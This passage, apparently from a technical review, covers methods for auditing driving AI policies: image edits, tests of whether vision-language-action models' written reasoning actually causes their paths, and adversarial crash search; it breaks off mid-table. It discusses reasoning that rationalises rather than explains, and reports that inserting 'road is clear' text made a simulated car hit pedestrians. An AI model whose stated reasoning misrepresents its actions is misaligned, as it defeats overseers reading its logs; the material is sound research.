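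Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took more care over such traces. Five people rated three removal tools on a five-point scale. The best tool, ObjectClear, can also remove shadows, reflections and glare, and averaged 4.61, while the others scored 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then checked the final pictures and rejected any that still gave the object away, for example by the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights. They also ran each model with its cameras blanked out, which shows how far its plan moves when it loses the whole picture. On one set of recordings, this moved AutoVLA's path by 2.58 metres on average and Alpamayo-1.5's by 3.28. Such a figure gives the auditor a scale for judging whether a shift of 10 centimetres is small for that model. (They edited the models' written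 reasoning as well as the pictures.)

Unfamiliar data may also have affected the exam scores, which come from nuScenes, because four of the six policies had not trained on that dataset. The 15 cases in 787 come from NAVSIM scenes, and only SimLingo, which learned to drive in simulation, was unfamiliar with that kind of data. Unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the weak response of the other five policies.

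Policies respond to some edits. Gagvani and colleagues produced 615 edited pictures for their single-camera planner, 193 of which turned a green light red. In one example, the new red light changed the plan from driving on to stopping completely, and in another, an added stop sign shortened the path. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the planner responds. The paper also shows failures. In one, the editing model added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the street and deleted some parked cars, so any change in the plan could have had several causes. In another, the stop sign was clear but the path barely shortened.

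### Adding hazards

Removing pedestrians can test only hazards that someone recorded. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead added hazards to nuScenes scenes, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. They defined 21 kinds of hazard and used a vision-language model to find scenes where each could plausibly occur, which left 3,446 of 17,850 combinations of scene and hazard. An automated review approved 3,181 pairs of original and edited pictures, and people who inspected 168 of these accepted 163.

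The human driver's recorded path is no longer a valid answer once there is a hole in the road. Luo and colleagues therefore mark out a hazard region and check whether the planned path enters it. The unsafe rate is the share of plans that do. A second measure, clearance compliance, is 0 for those plans, and for the others it is

the smaller of 1 and (distance from the hazard / required distance)

If the required distance is 1 metre, a path that passes at 0.6 metres scores 0.6. The last column below shows how far the plan moved on average when the hazard appeared.

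| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Shift in plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

AutoVLA did badly here too, although the hazards and scoring differ from the Check-Up's. Löwens and colleagues found that DrivoR can score well on NAVSIM without seeing the current scene, and its result here fits that finding. Impromptu VLA's plans moved the most, but ST-P3's were slightly safer. Some plans moved in the wrong direction or not far enough.

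The plans moved much further than in the Check-Up, but it is unclear how much of that movement was a response to the hazards. ExceptionDrive has no equivalent of the night-style edit, so it is unknown how far the same plans would have moved after an equally large but harmless change, such as a new billboard beside the road. The unsafe rates may also include unavoidable cases, because a hazard that appears close in front of a moving car can leave no safe path. The main results include no human or rule-based driver to show how many of these cases were avoidable.

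### Removing every object in turn

An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular cause can remove each object separately and see which removal matters most. Panda, Maia and colleagues did this with Alpamayo 1 in *What Do They See?* (2026), using 210 nuScenes scenes to produce 3,062 pairs of pictures. The model received much less than its usual input: a single still picture from the front camera, with the inputs from all other cameras set to zero.

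Removing a bus moved the average plan by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Larger objects tended to matter more, but traffic lights mattered more than their size would suggest. Removing red lights moved the plan by 0.76 metres and green ones by 0.23, though the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. These averages look sensible, but the results for individual scenes often do not, such as one in which the most influential object was a tennis racket.

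Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, and Panda and colleagues ran the whole test three times with different random seeds. Across the runs, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and only 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. They conclude that the model draws on the scene as a whole and rarely depends on one object. This may be true, particularly where a pedestrian and two red lights all give the same reason to stop, but random variation between runs would also change the rankings. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human's, which is about what chance would give. Running the model several times on the same unedited picture would show how much its path varies through randomness alone. DiffusionDrive also has a random element, but Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same seed for both pictures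 in a pair.

### Following the edit through the network

Panda and colleagues also compared Alpamayo 1's internal activity for the two pictures in each pair. The network has an image encoder, a language model and a final part that generates the path. At each layer, they measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors, so a difference of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction.

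In the image encoder, the reported differences at the removed object's position were around −0.0000001. The paper presents the negative sign as evidence that the painted area is more uniform than the original. But a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the difference cannot be negative, and rounding 32-bit numbers normally produces errors of this size. Later parts of the network responded to the edit, so it must have changed the encoder's output somewhere, and the measurement probably missed that change.

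In the language model, the difference stayed flat for about 15 layers and then grew, most of all for buses. It was very small again, with a median of 0.0002, when the model passed its result to the path generator. The researchers divided the cases into four groups, based on whether this last difference was above or below its median and whether the change in the best path's accuracy was above or below its median.

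| | Large change in path accuracy | Small change in path accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large internal difference | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Small internal difference | 16.9% | 33.1% |

If the internal difference and the change in the path were unrelated, each group would contain about 25% of the cases, so the internal difference does give some information about the path. The hardest group to explain is the one with a small internal difference and a large change in the path. In one such case, the plan moved by 1.18 metres. Panda and colleagues suggest that the object's influence reached the path generator by a route they did not measure. The generator may also have magnified a tiny difference, or its random element may have produced a different path.

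They acknowledge that comparing activity cannot identify which computations caused the change. An auditor could investigate this by intervening on the policy as it processes the picture without the pedestrian, copying in activity from the original picture one layer at a time to see where the original plan returns. If it returned at a layer of the language model, the information passing through that layer would be enough to restore the response to the pedestrian.

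## Does a car's written reasoning explain its driving?

Some vision-language-action models write a reason, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk," before they plan a path. If that sentence recorded the cause of the plan, an auditor could read a log after a crash instead of editing pictures or searching the network's activity. In their NVIDIA survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that people can read such text and compare it with traffic rules. They also warn that a separate part of the model may have produced the path, which would make the text a rationalisation.

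### Two routes from the scene to the path

AutoVLA writes a structured chain of reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for short movements. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a path generator uses both the sentence and the image features. ORION, trained in CARLA, answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right decision. It condenses the result into one planning token, and another component generates the path from that token.

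All of these models produce the text and the path in two steps:

p(text, path | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(path | text, scene)

"Scene" covers the camera pictures, the car's recent motion and any route instructions. It also appears in the last term, so the path generator can use the scene directly without relying on the text. Removing it from that term would force the path generator to rely on the text, but it would then lose every detail the text left out, such as the exact position of the kerb.

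### Reasoning can help without being the cause

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives evidence of functional reasoning, since its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. Learning to write reasons might improve a network's features during training even if the path generator later does not use the sentences.

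Foutter and colleagues compared the written reasoning and planned paths of two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, in 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers compared these judgements with the errors in the paths. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later version's text was also better, but it also improved in some scenes where neither text fitted and in some where the earlier text was better. The quality of the text was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the path. This comparison cannot show that either version's path does not depend on its text, because the extra training may have improved the path generator. Testing that requires changing the text while keeping the model and the scene the same.

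### Changing the words

Manalu and colleagues let each of four models write its reasoning, then edited the text, fed it back in and recorded the new path. They either deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it as a different one, negated it with a template, or inserted a decision from another scene.

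Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = shift caused by the edit − shift caused by the paraphrase

If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is 0.6 metres. The table shows average effects in metres, alongside how far the path shifted when the researchers blanked out the cameras.

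| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from 799 nuScenes scenes, and the other figures come from 349 real driving events in an NVIDIA dataset. AutoVLA showed the same broad pattern on both datasets.

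AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning, while Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite. All three changes to the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path substantially, but deleting the sentence had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. A wrong sentence can evidently steer this model, although it plans much the same path with no sentence. An auditor who tried only deletion would therefore conclude that the text was irrelevant, whereas changing the decision alone would suggest that the text controlled the driving.

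Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling between the written reasoning and the driving as weak, because changing the decision in the text had at most 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by only a metre or so, less than blanking the cameras does. The distances also do not show whether the path moved in the direction given in the new text.

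For AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, the researchers also removed from the images the object that each model had named as its reason, then had the model write its reasoning and plan a path again. The models never wrote as if the missing object were still there, so their descriptions do depend on what the cameras show. However, the new path did not always match the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 switched its stated manoeuvre from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. The paper does not report how often such mismatches occurred.

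### Agreement is weak evidence

A simpler check is whether the car goes in the direction given in its text. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's unedited text named a left or right manoeuvre and noted which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because their text often describes small nudges. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was initially pointing.

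Even so, these results contrast sharply with the table. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path but had little effect on it, while Alpamayo-1.5's text had more effect but matched far less often. Text can match the path without influencing it, because the same bend or pedestrian may influence both.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory, found the same split in CARLA. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down was compatible with its action at least 74% of the time in every kind of scene. The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road, which shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by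 0.85 metres, so the text's effect on the path did not come from its meaning.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On the same empty road, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened its two-second path by 0.35 metres and a sentence about a car shortened it by 0.39, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08. When the researchers inserted the sentence about a car at every step of a closed-loop drive, the car had covered 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. They then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for another car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it had stopped for all of these obstacles.

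Alpamayo learned from real footage, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CARLA's unfamiliar pictures made it lean more heavily on text. They therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, obtained a different result from a real nuScenes scene, where contradictory reasoning left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged. They tried this on only one scene, and the two results are compatible if the text matters most where the visual evidence is weak. (Their main finding, that accuracy on causal questions was unrelated to path accuracy across 13 models, compares models with one another. It does not test whether any one of them uses its own text.)

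### The case for a bypass

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) argue in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that current training produces text as a by-product of planning. They trained versions of the same vision-language model on about 50,000 nuPlan samples, withholding different information from each, and scored each version's three-second plans against recorded driving.

| Version | Open-loop score |
|---|---|
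| Writes reasoning, sees pictures, knows the car's motion and route | 92.6 |
| The same, without reasoning | 92.6 |
| The same, without reasoning or pictures | 92.9 |
| Writes reasoning and sees pictures, without motion or route | 54.6 |

The version with neither reasoning nor pictures planned as well as the full one, so the motion and route data must have been enough. Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the full version's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and its score fell only to 92.4. In another test, on a version with additional reinforcement learning, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movements, and the plan switched direction to match. In every case they inspected, the text still correctly justified the original direction.

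The test may partly explain this result. Over three seconds, a car's speed and heading largely determine where it will be, as Löwens and colleagues found with NAVSIM, so the models had little to gain from using their own reasoning. They would gain more in a test of sudden hazards. The choice of test is less likely to explain the result with mirrored histories, because there the text contained the right answer and the plan went the other way.

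### Can training tie the path to the words?

The opposing view is that the link between reasoning and driving is weak because training seldom rewards it. Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct format, but not paths that matched the text, so its failure to restore the link is unsurprising. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), the model fills in predefined fields so that simple rules can check them against its chosen manoeuvre and reward agreement.

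Foutter and colleagues go further and check each step of the reasoning. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then produces a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that five pairs are consistent:

- the picture and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
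- the justification and the path

The driving model's reward combines the accuracy of its path, the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and a term for correct format. If Pinocchio assigns 0.9 to all five pairs, the sum is −0.53. If one pair drops to 0.1, the sum is −2.72, so a single contradiction lowers the reward substantially even when the other four pairs are consistent.

The researchers trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. The other three in the table all start from "Imitation only".

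| Training | Consistent overall | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper's headline gains in faithfulness of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. Most of the advantage over the expert-reasoning reward came from the two pairs that include the path. The expert-reasoning reward was better at making the text fit the picture.

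Google's Gemini supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and also judged the final results behind these scores, so the driving model may partly have learned Gemini's tendencies. In a check on 100 samples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four people on 87% to 95% of the judgements, depending on the pair.

The researchers also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's text and path both responded, for matching reasons, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement.

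Consistency is also a weaker property than faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful model must pass all five checks, but acknowledge that a model can pass them all while computing its path some other way. A reward for agreement can train the model to make its path follow the text, or to write text that predicts a path it has already computed internally. Foutter and colleagues did not rewrite their trained model's reasoning to find out which had happened.

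The two Alpamayo versions offer the best available evidence that training can make the words matter. Manalu and colleagues found that negating the decision moved the path by 0.60 metres in Alpamayo-1.5 and only 0.10 in the released Alpamayo-R1, which had no reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues also measured effects three to five times as large in the newer model. The cause is less certain. According to Manalu and colleagues, the versions differ only in their final training, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. And whatever strengthened the influence of the text did not make left and right match the path any more often. (NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which none of these studies tested.)

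On present evidence, training can increase the influence of the text, but nobody has shown that it closes the bypass.

### Checking the plan before acting

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and reject actions that do not match what it wrote. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms. The robot writes a short plan, such as picking up a soup can, and generates ten candidate sequences of movements. A simulator predicts how each would end, and a separate vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes this check.

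In simulated household tasks, this raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar skills. When the camera viewpoint and background changed, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time. The check cannot help if all ten candidates are bad, and the checking model sometimes misjudges fine contact between gripper and object.

Wu and colleagues did not test the method on cars. They made their predictions by running copies of the simulator the robot was working in, whereas a car would have to predict what real drivers and pedestrians will do. Choosing among ten candidate actions took 347 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres. The check makes the stated plan a cause of the action, because the plan determines which candidate the robot carries out, but it doesn't test whether the stated reason is the real one. A car that wrote "stop because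 of the cyclist" would pass by stopping, even if it had planned to stop because of a shadow.

### Reading a reasoning log after a crash

Suppose the car in the van example hits the cyclist, and its log reads "Pull out to pass the parked van, since the oncoming lane is clear." If the recorded images show the cyclist, the text was wrong. But the log does not establish that the path generator had the same error. The path generator may have detected the cyclist but miscalculated the gap, or it may have continued the car's existing movement.

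The planner can still be wrong when the text is correct, as the mirrored histories showed. It can also respond to a hazard that the text doesn't mention. In the painted-hazard test, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded in 32% of cases, but its text did so in only 18%. Objects named in the text also need to be checked against the images, because they may not be there. Nguyen and colleagues found that in scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, up to 72% of ORION's texts described things that were not there.

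To learn whether the sentence contributed to the crash, the investigator has to rerun the same model version with the recorded inputs and the same random seed. Putting the original sentence back should reproduce the original path exactly, as it did in all 24 of Nguyen and colleagues' control experiments. The investigator can then replace the sentence with a paraphrase or a corrected version ("Wait, since a cyclist is approaching"), or remove it. Tang and colleagues advise keeping replacements plausible and judging the result by the manoeuvre, not by exact coordinates.

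If the car still pulls out after the correction, correcting its written reasoning would not have prevented the crash, and engineers need to examine how its inputs affect its driving without going through the text. If the car waits after the correction but pulls out with the paraphrase, the corrected text would have been enough to stop it, but this does not prove that the original text caused the mistake. If the car also pulls out with no sentence, the camera images and its own motion were enough to cause the mistake.

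## What do learned attacks reveal about why a policy fails?

An adversary is a program that searches for ways to make a driving policy fail. It can produce hundreds of crashes in simulation, whereas a driving log lets an investigator study only crashes that have already happened. An auditor can replay each simulated crash with a single detail changed.

*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attacks that alter what the policy observes, for instance by adding faint noise to its input, from attacks that control the surrounding vehicles and learn which behaviour leads the car into a crash. Liu and colleagues chose to control vehicles because noise designed to fool a network may never occur on a road, whereas another driver can slow down or pull alongside at any time. For an auditor, an altered input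 mainly tests how the policy interprets a scene, while hostile traffic also tests how it predicts other vehicles and plans around them.

### Why a list of crashes is not a diagnosis

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that explaining failures takes a lot of work even after they have been found. The researchers tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, in 20,635 simulated scenarios and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, including collisions and cars that stopped and never moved again. They used the system's internal messages and simulator data to group these behaviours into 156 distinct cases, then traced the cases by hand to 15 root causes.

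Each of the 15 causes accounted for about 35 hazardous behaviours on average. An engineer who judged faults by the number of crashes might have spent months on one that the search happened to trigger often. Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes. The problems disappeared without apparent side effects, which is good evidence that those four diagnoses were right.

Apollo's planner made this easier because people had structured it by hand. It first assigns the situation to one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights, and then runs a fixed sequence of stages and tasks. Its messages can show which stage or task was active when the car went wrong. An end-to-end policy produces no such messages, so researchers have tried to make the attacks easier to interpret.

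### Searching over a few quantities that people can name

An attack is easier to understand if the adversary can change only features that we can name. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator to see how policies that drive from camera images would react. A few numbers, such as the position and angle of the lines, described each attack. The lines look much like skid marks, and few human drivers would react to them.

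The lines caused lane violations and crashes. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt and driving straight was the hardest. In some cases the lines led the car along a route the researchers had chosen, such as a left turn instead of a right one.

To find out why, Boloor and colleagues projected the network's internal activity back onto the input image. The results suggested that the network responded to the lines partly as if they were a kerb or barrier of the kind it often met during left turns, and so steered sharply left. If that is correct, the policy had learned a shortcut that linked kerb-like edges to steering left. However, the activity only resembled that seen in left turns, which does not establish the cause. An auditor could test the explanation by repainting the lines in the same place so that they no longer looked like a kerb, then checking whether the car still turned left.

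In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) wanted to map all the conditions in which a policy fails, whereas most earlier attacks had produced isolated examples. For a driving policy in CARLA, they varied the weather and the camera's height and pitch (its up-or-down tilt). They ran the policy under 1,000 random combinations, kept the 100 with the worst driving, and trained a generator to produce similar combinations.

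Random combinations made the policy fail in 8% of tests on straight roads, 18% of tests with one turn, and 48% of tests that required navigating between two points. Combinations from the improved generator made it fail in every test, as did combinations chosen by a standard regression method fitted to the same 1,000 runs. The simpler regression method was therefore enough for three quantities.

Slight changes in the camera's height and pitch had a large effect, while the weather mattered least. This is the more useful result for an audit, because an engineer could conclude that the policy might fail in a taller vehicle and that training it with varied camera positions might help. But the search could not have revealed a problem with cyclists or oncoming traffic, because it never varied them. Adding more quantities would take a lot more driving time, and even with three, 1,000 runs of 15 minutes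 each amount to 250 hours.

### Describing the traffic with a rule

When other road users cause the crash, the attack unfolds over time and is harder to summarise. Suppose a simulator varies six quantities every fifth of a second, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensors. Describing a three-second attack then takes 90 numbers. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents a method that searches for a short rule describing traffic that leads to a crash.

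The rules use signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. It combines comparisons such as "acceleration is at most 1" with "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually". A rule can also specify a time period, as in "always, during the first half second, the oncoming vehicle accelerates hard".

The search starts with 1,000 random rules. For each rule, the program generates traffic that obeys it and leaves everything the rule does not mention to a probability model of normal behaviour. It then runs the car in that traffic and gives the rule a score:

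score = average of (probability of the traffic if the car crashes, otherwise 0)

The program keeps the rules with the best scores, changes parts of some, combines parts of others, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Suppose one rule leads to a crash in all ten trials, but the traffic in each trial has a probability of only 0.01, so the rule's score is 0.01. A second rule leads to a crash in five of ten trials, with traffic that has a probability of 0.04, so its score is 0.02 and it ranks higher. The search thus favours fairly ordinary traffic that often causes a crash over very unusual traffic that always does.

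### A pedestrian crossing, worked through

In one experiment, a car approaches a crossing at 11.7 metres per second (42 km/h) from 35 metres away. A pedestrian 4 metres from the centre of the lane walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The car should stop. The search found this rule:

always (aₓ = 0.019 and aᵧ = −0.026)

Here aₓ is the pedestrian's acceleration along the road and aᵧ the acceleration across it, in metres per second squared. Both are close to zero, so the rule means that the pedestrian keeps walking at almost the same pace. After t seconds, the pedestrian has moved this many metres across the road:

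1.5 × t − ½ × 0.026 × t²

After 3 seconds this comes to 4.38 metres, which puts the pedestrian 0.38 metres past the centre of the lane. A car that did not brake would cover 35.1 metres in that time and just reach the crossing. The collision that Corso and Kochenderfer illustrate happens at 3.0 seconds, so the car can have slowed only a little. The car crashed in all 500 trials that followed the rule with the sensor errors left to chance.

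This shows an auditor that the car fails in a very ordinary situation, which would not be obvious from a list of 90 numbers. The rule covers only what the pedestrian does, so it does not explain why the car failed to stop. At 2 metres per second squared, the braking rate set as comfortable for this car, the car would need 34 of the 35 metres to stop. It may have braked too gently, or it may have begun to brake only when the pedestrian entered its lane, and those faults need different repairs.

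The rule is also too exact. It fixes both accelerations to three decimal places, so it describes a single walk across the road, and only the sensor errors vary between trials. An auditor would want to know how much the accelerations could change before the crashes stopped, and could find out by gradually widening the range the rule allows.

In a version with larger sensor errors, the best rule had a third condition, that the sensors added 0.26 metres per second to the pedestrian's crossing speed. Corso and Kochenderfer conclude that the error made the car misjudge where the pedestrian was. Deleting that condition and repeating the trials would test this. If the car crashed just as often, the sensor error would not be needed to explain the crash.

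A more informative rule came from a left turn across oncoming traffic. The oncoming vehicle switched on its indicator at the start of the simulation but then drove straight. The tested car expected it to turn, began its own turn and crashed in 99.4% of trials. This diagnosis is convincing because the tested car was a hand-written driver model programmed to predict traffic from turn signals. An auditor couldn't look that up in a learned policy and would have to rerun the same traffic with the indicator off to check the diagnosis.

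Other rules explained less. From a different starting position, the best rule was that the oncoming vehicle either signals or brakes hard within the first 0.36 seconds. Only 16% of trials that followed it ended in a crash, so the rule left out most of what decided the outcome. That crash rate was still about 90 times the rate of the comparison method, which only made rare events more common.

### Asking for different kinds of crash

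An adversary trained by reinforcement learning tends to settle on whichever failure is easiest to cause, as Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AED*. Even a thousand crashes may then have the same cause, while the policy's other weaknesses stay hidden. AED avoids this by using a language model to help train a separate group of attackers for each type of accident.

The language model receives a description of the simulator and of an accident type, such as a collision while the tested car changes to the left lane. It writes six candidate reward functions, the formulas that determine what the attackers learn to do. The researchers train attackers with each one, and a person watches videos of the results and chooses the best function. Another model then learns from examples to distinguish the intended type of accident from other types and from crashes that were not the tested car's fault.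 Its ratings guide another round of training.

The last step made a large difference in a case study with three attackers on a motorway. After the first round, 37% of the recorded runs were left-lane-change accidents that were the tested policy's fault, 1% were rear-end collisions, and 62% were useless. After the second round, 89% were useful left-lane-change accidents.

The table shows how often each of three attackers caused each type of crash against the same tested policy, which was trained by reinforcement learning. It counts only crashes that were the tested policy's fault. The comparison method uses a single reward function written by experts.

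| Road | Crash type | Expert-written reward | AED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Left lane change | 58.2% | 88.9% |
| Motorway | Right lane change | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Motorway | Rear-end | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Roundabout | Left lane change | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Roundabout | Right lane change | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Roundabout | Rear-end | 0.0% | 5.0% |

AED clearly found more on the motorway. Its results were weak in the roundabout, where it never exceeded 25% against any of the three policies and the expert-written reward sometimes did better.

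Qiu and colleagues also report that AED found two to three types of failure in three training runs, while the older method usually found one or two. The comparison favours AED because each of its three runs aimed at a different type from a list of three, whereas the older method used the same reward every time. AED can find the types on its list more reliably, but it is unlikely to discover others. The names of the types also don't fully explain the failures. "Left lane change" identifies the manoeuvre that went wrong, but the policy might have overlooked the other vehicle, misjudged its speed or accepted too small a gap.

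### Whose fault is the crash?

An adversary that only has to cause crashes can ram the car, which reveals nothing about the policy. A crash caused by a false turn signal is harder to judge, because a careful human driver might also have believed the signal. So researchers need a rule for deciding which crashes count as failures of the policy.

Liu and colleagues' hazard arbitration reward gives the attackers 10 points if the tested car crashes and takes away 10.5 if one of them changes lanes or accelerates or brakes beyond a set limit. Swerving into the car therefore loses them more points than the crash gains, so they have to find a calmer way to make it fail.

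On a simulated motorway, two attackers learned to box in a car trained with reinforcement learning, one driving ahead of it and the other beside it. The car tried to overtake through the gap between them and crashed. In other runs, the attackers occupied the neighbouring lane, and the car failed to slow down and ran into the vehicle in front. Both crashes suggest that the policy relied on changing lanes to avoid hazards and braked too little when it couldn't change lanes. An auditor could test this by removing the attacker from the neighbouring lane and checking whether the car changed lanes safely.

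A calm attacker does not guarantee that the car could have avoided the crash, however. Liu and colleagues judged responsibility by common sense, from the behaviour of the vehicles. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a more explicit test in a system called CARS. They replay each crash with the other vehicle on exactly the same path, but replace the tested planner with a model of a careful and competent driver. If this reference driver avoids the collision, they hold the tested planner responsible:

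responsible = (the tested planner crashes) and (the reference driver does not)

The main reference driver comes from United Nations rules for automated lane keeping. It follows the tested car's recorded path and can only brake, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a vehicle stops abruptly in front of it, the reference driver can stop in about 18 metres, including the distance covered while it reacts and the braking force builds up. A crash would therefore count against the planner if the gap was 20 metres, but not if it was 15.

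CARS trained its adversary against one planner on nuScenes scenes. The researchers then tested the same adversary, without further training, against two others.

| Tested planner | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner used in training | 362 | 88.7% |
| Simplified version of that planner | 158 | 87.8% |
| CTG, a planner with a different design | 271 | 86.0% |

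The rate barely changed from one planner to another, so the adversary had learned more than the quirks of the planner it trained against. Each rate is a share of the crashes that occurred, so it does not show how often that planner crashed.

The reward that Xiao and colleagues publish for CARS has no term for responsibility, although they describe the method as steering its adversary towards crashes for which the tested car is responsible. The adversary is rewarded for approaching the car, closing in from the side and hitting it, and the researchers work out responsibility afterwards. The high rate is probably due more to how the adversary moves than to the reward. It fell to 45.2% when they restricted the adversary's motion model to one typical manoeuvre at a time, instead of up to eight.

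Whether a crash counts as the planner's failure also depends on the reference driver. A Japanese model of a competent driver would have avoided 79.7% of the crashes in the main test, and a formal set of safe-distance rules would have avoided 97.1%. All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8%, which is a safer figure to quote if people disagree about the standard. In recordings from a German roundabout, the main reference driver avoided only 57.5%, partly because braking alone resolves fewer conflicts there. Crashes that the car could have avoided only by steering don't count as anyone's failure, which favours the planner in this respect.

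In another respect, the test may be too strict. The adversary chose its path to meet the tested car at a particular place and time, and it does not react in the replay, so a reference driver who slows down slightly may avoid the crash only by arriving late. Letting the adversary respond to the reference driver would show how many of the 362 crashes were really avoidable. The test also covers only vehicles, so it could not determine who was to blame if the car in the van example hit the cyclist.

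### Wrong forecasts and wrong plans

Once an auditor knows that the car should have avoided a crash, the next step is to find the part that failed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Challenger* for policies that drive from cameras. Challenger takes a recorded nuScenes scene, gives one vehicle a more aggressive path, and generates matching video for all six cameras. It discards any scene where the aggressive vehicle hits something or where the human driver's recorded path would no longer be safe. Every remaining scene therefore has a safe path, although the policy has to find it without knowing what will happen.

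The table shows how often the policies' plans led to a collision, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The middle column is a control in which the researchers regenerated the video without changing the traffic.

| Policy | Original video | Regenerated video | Aggressive vehicle |
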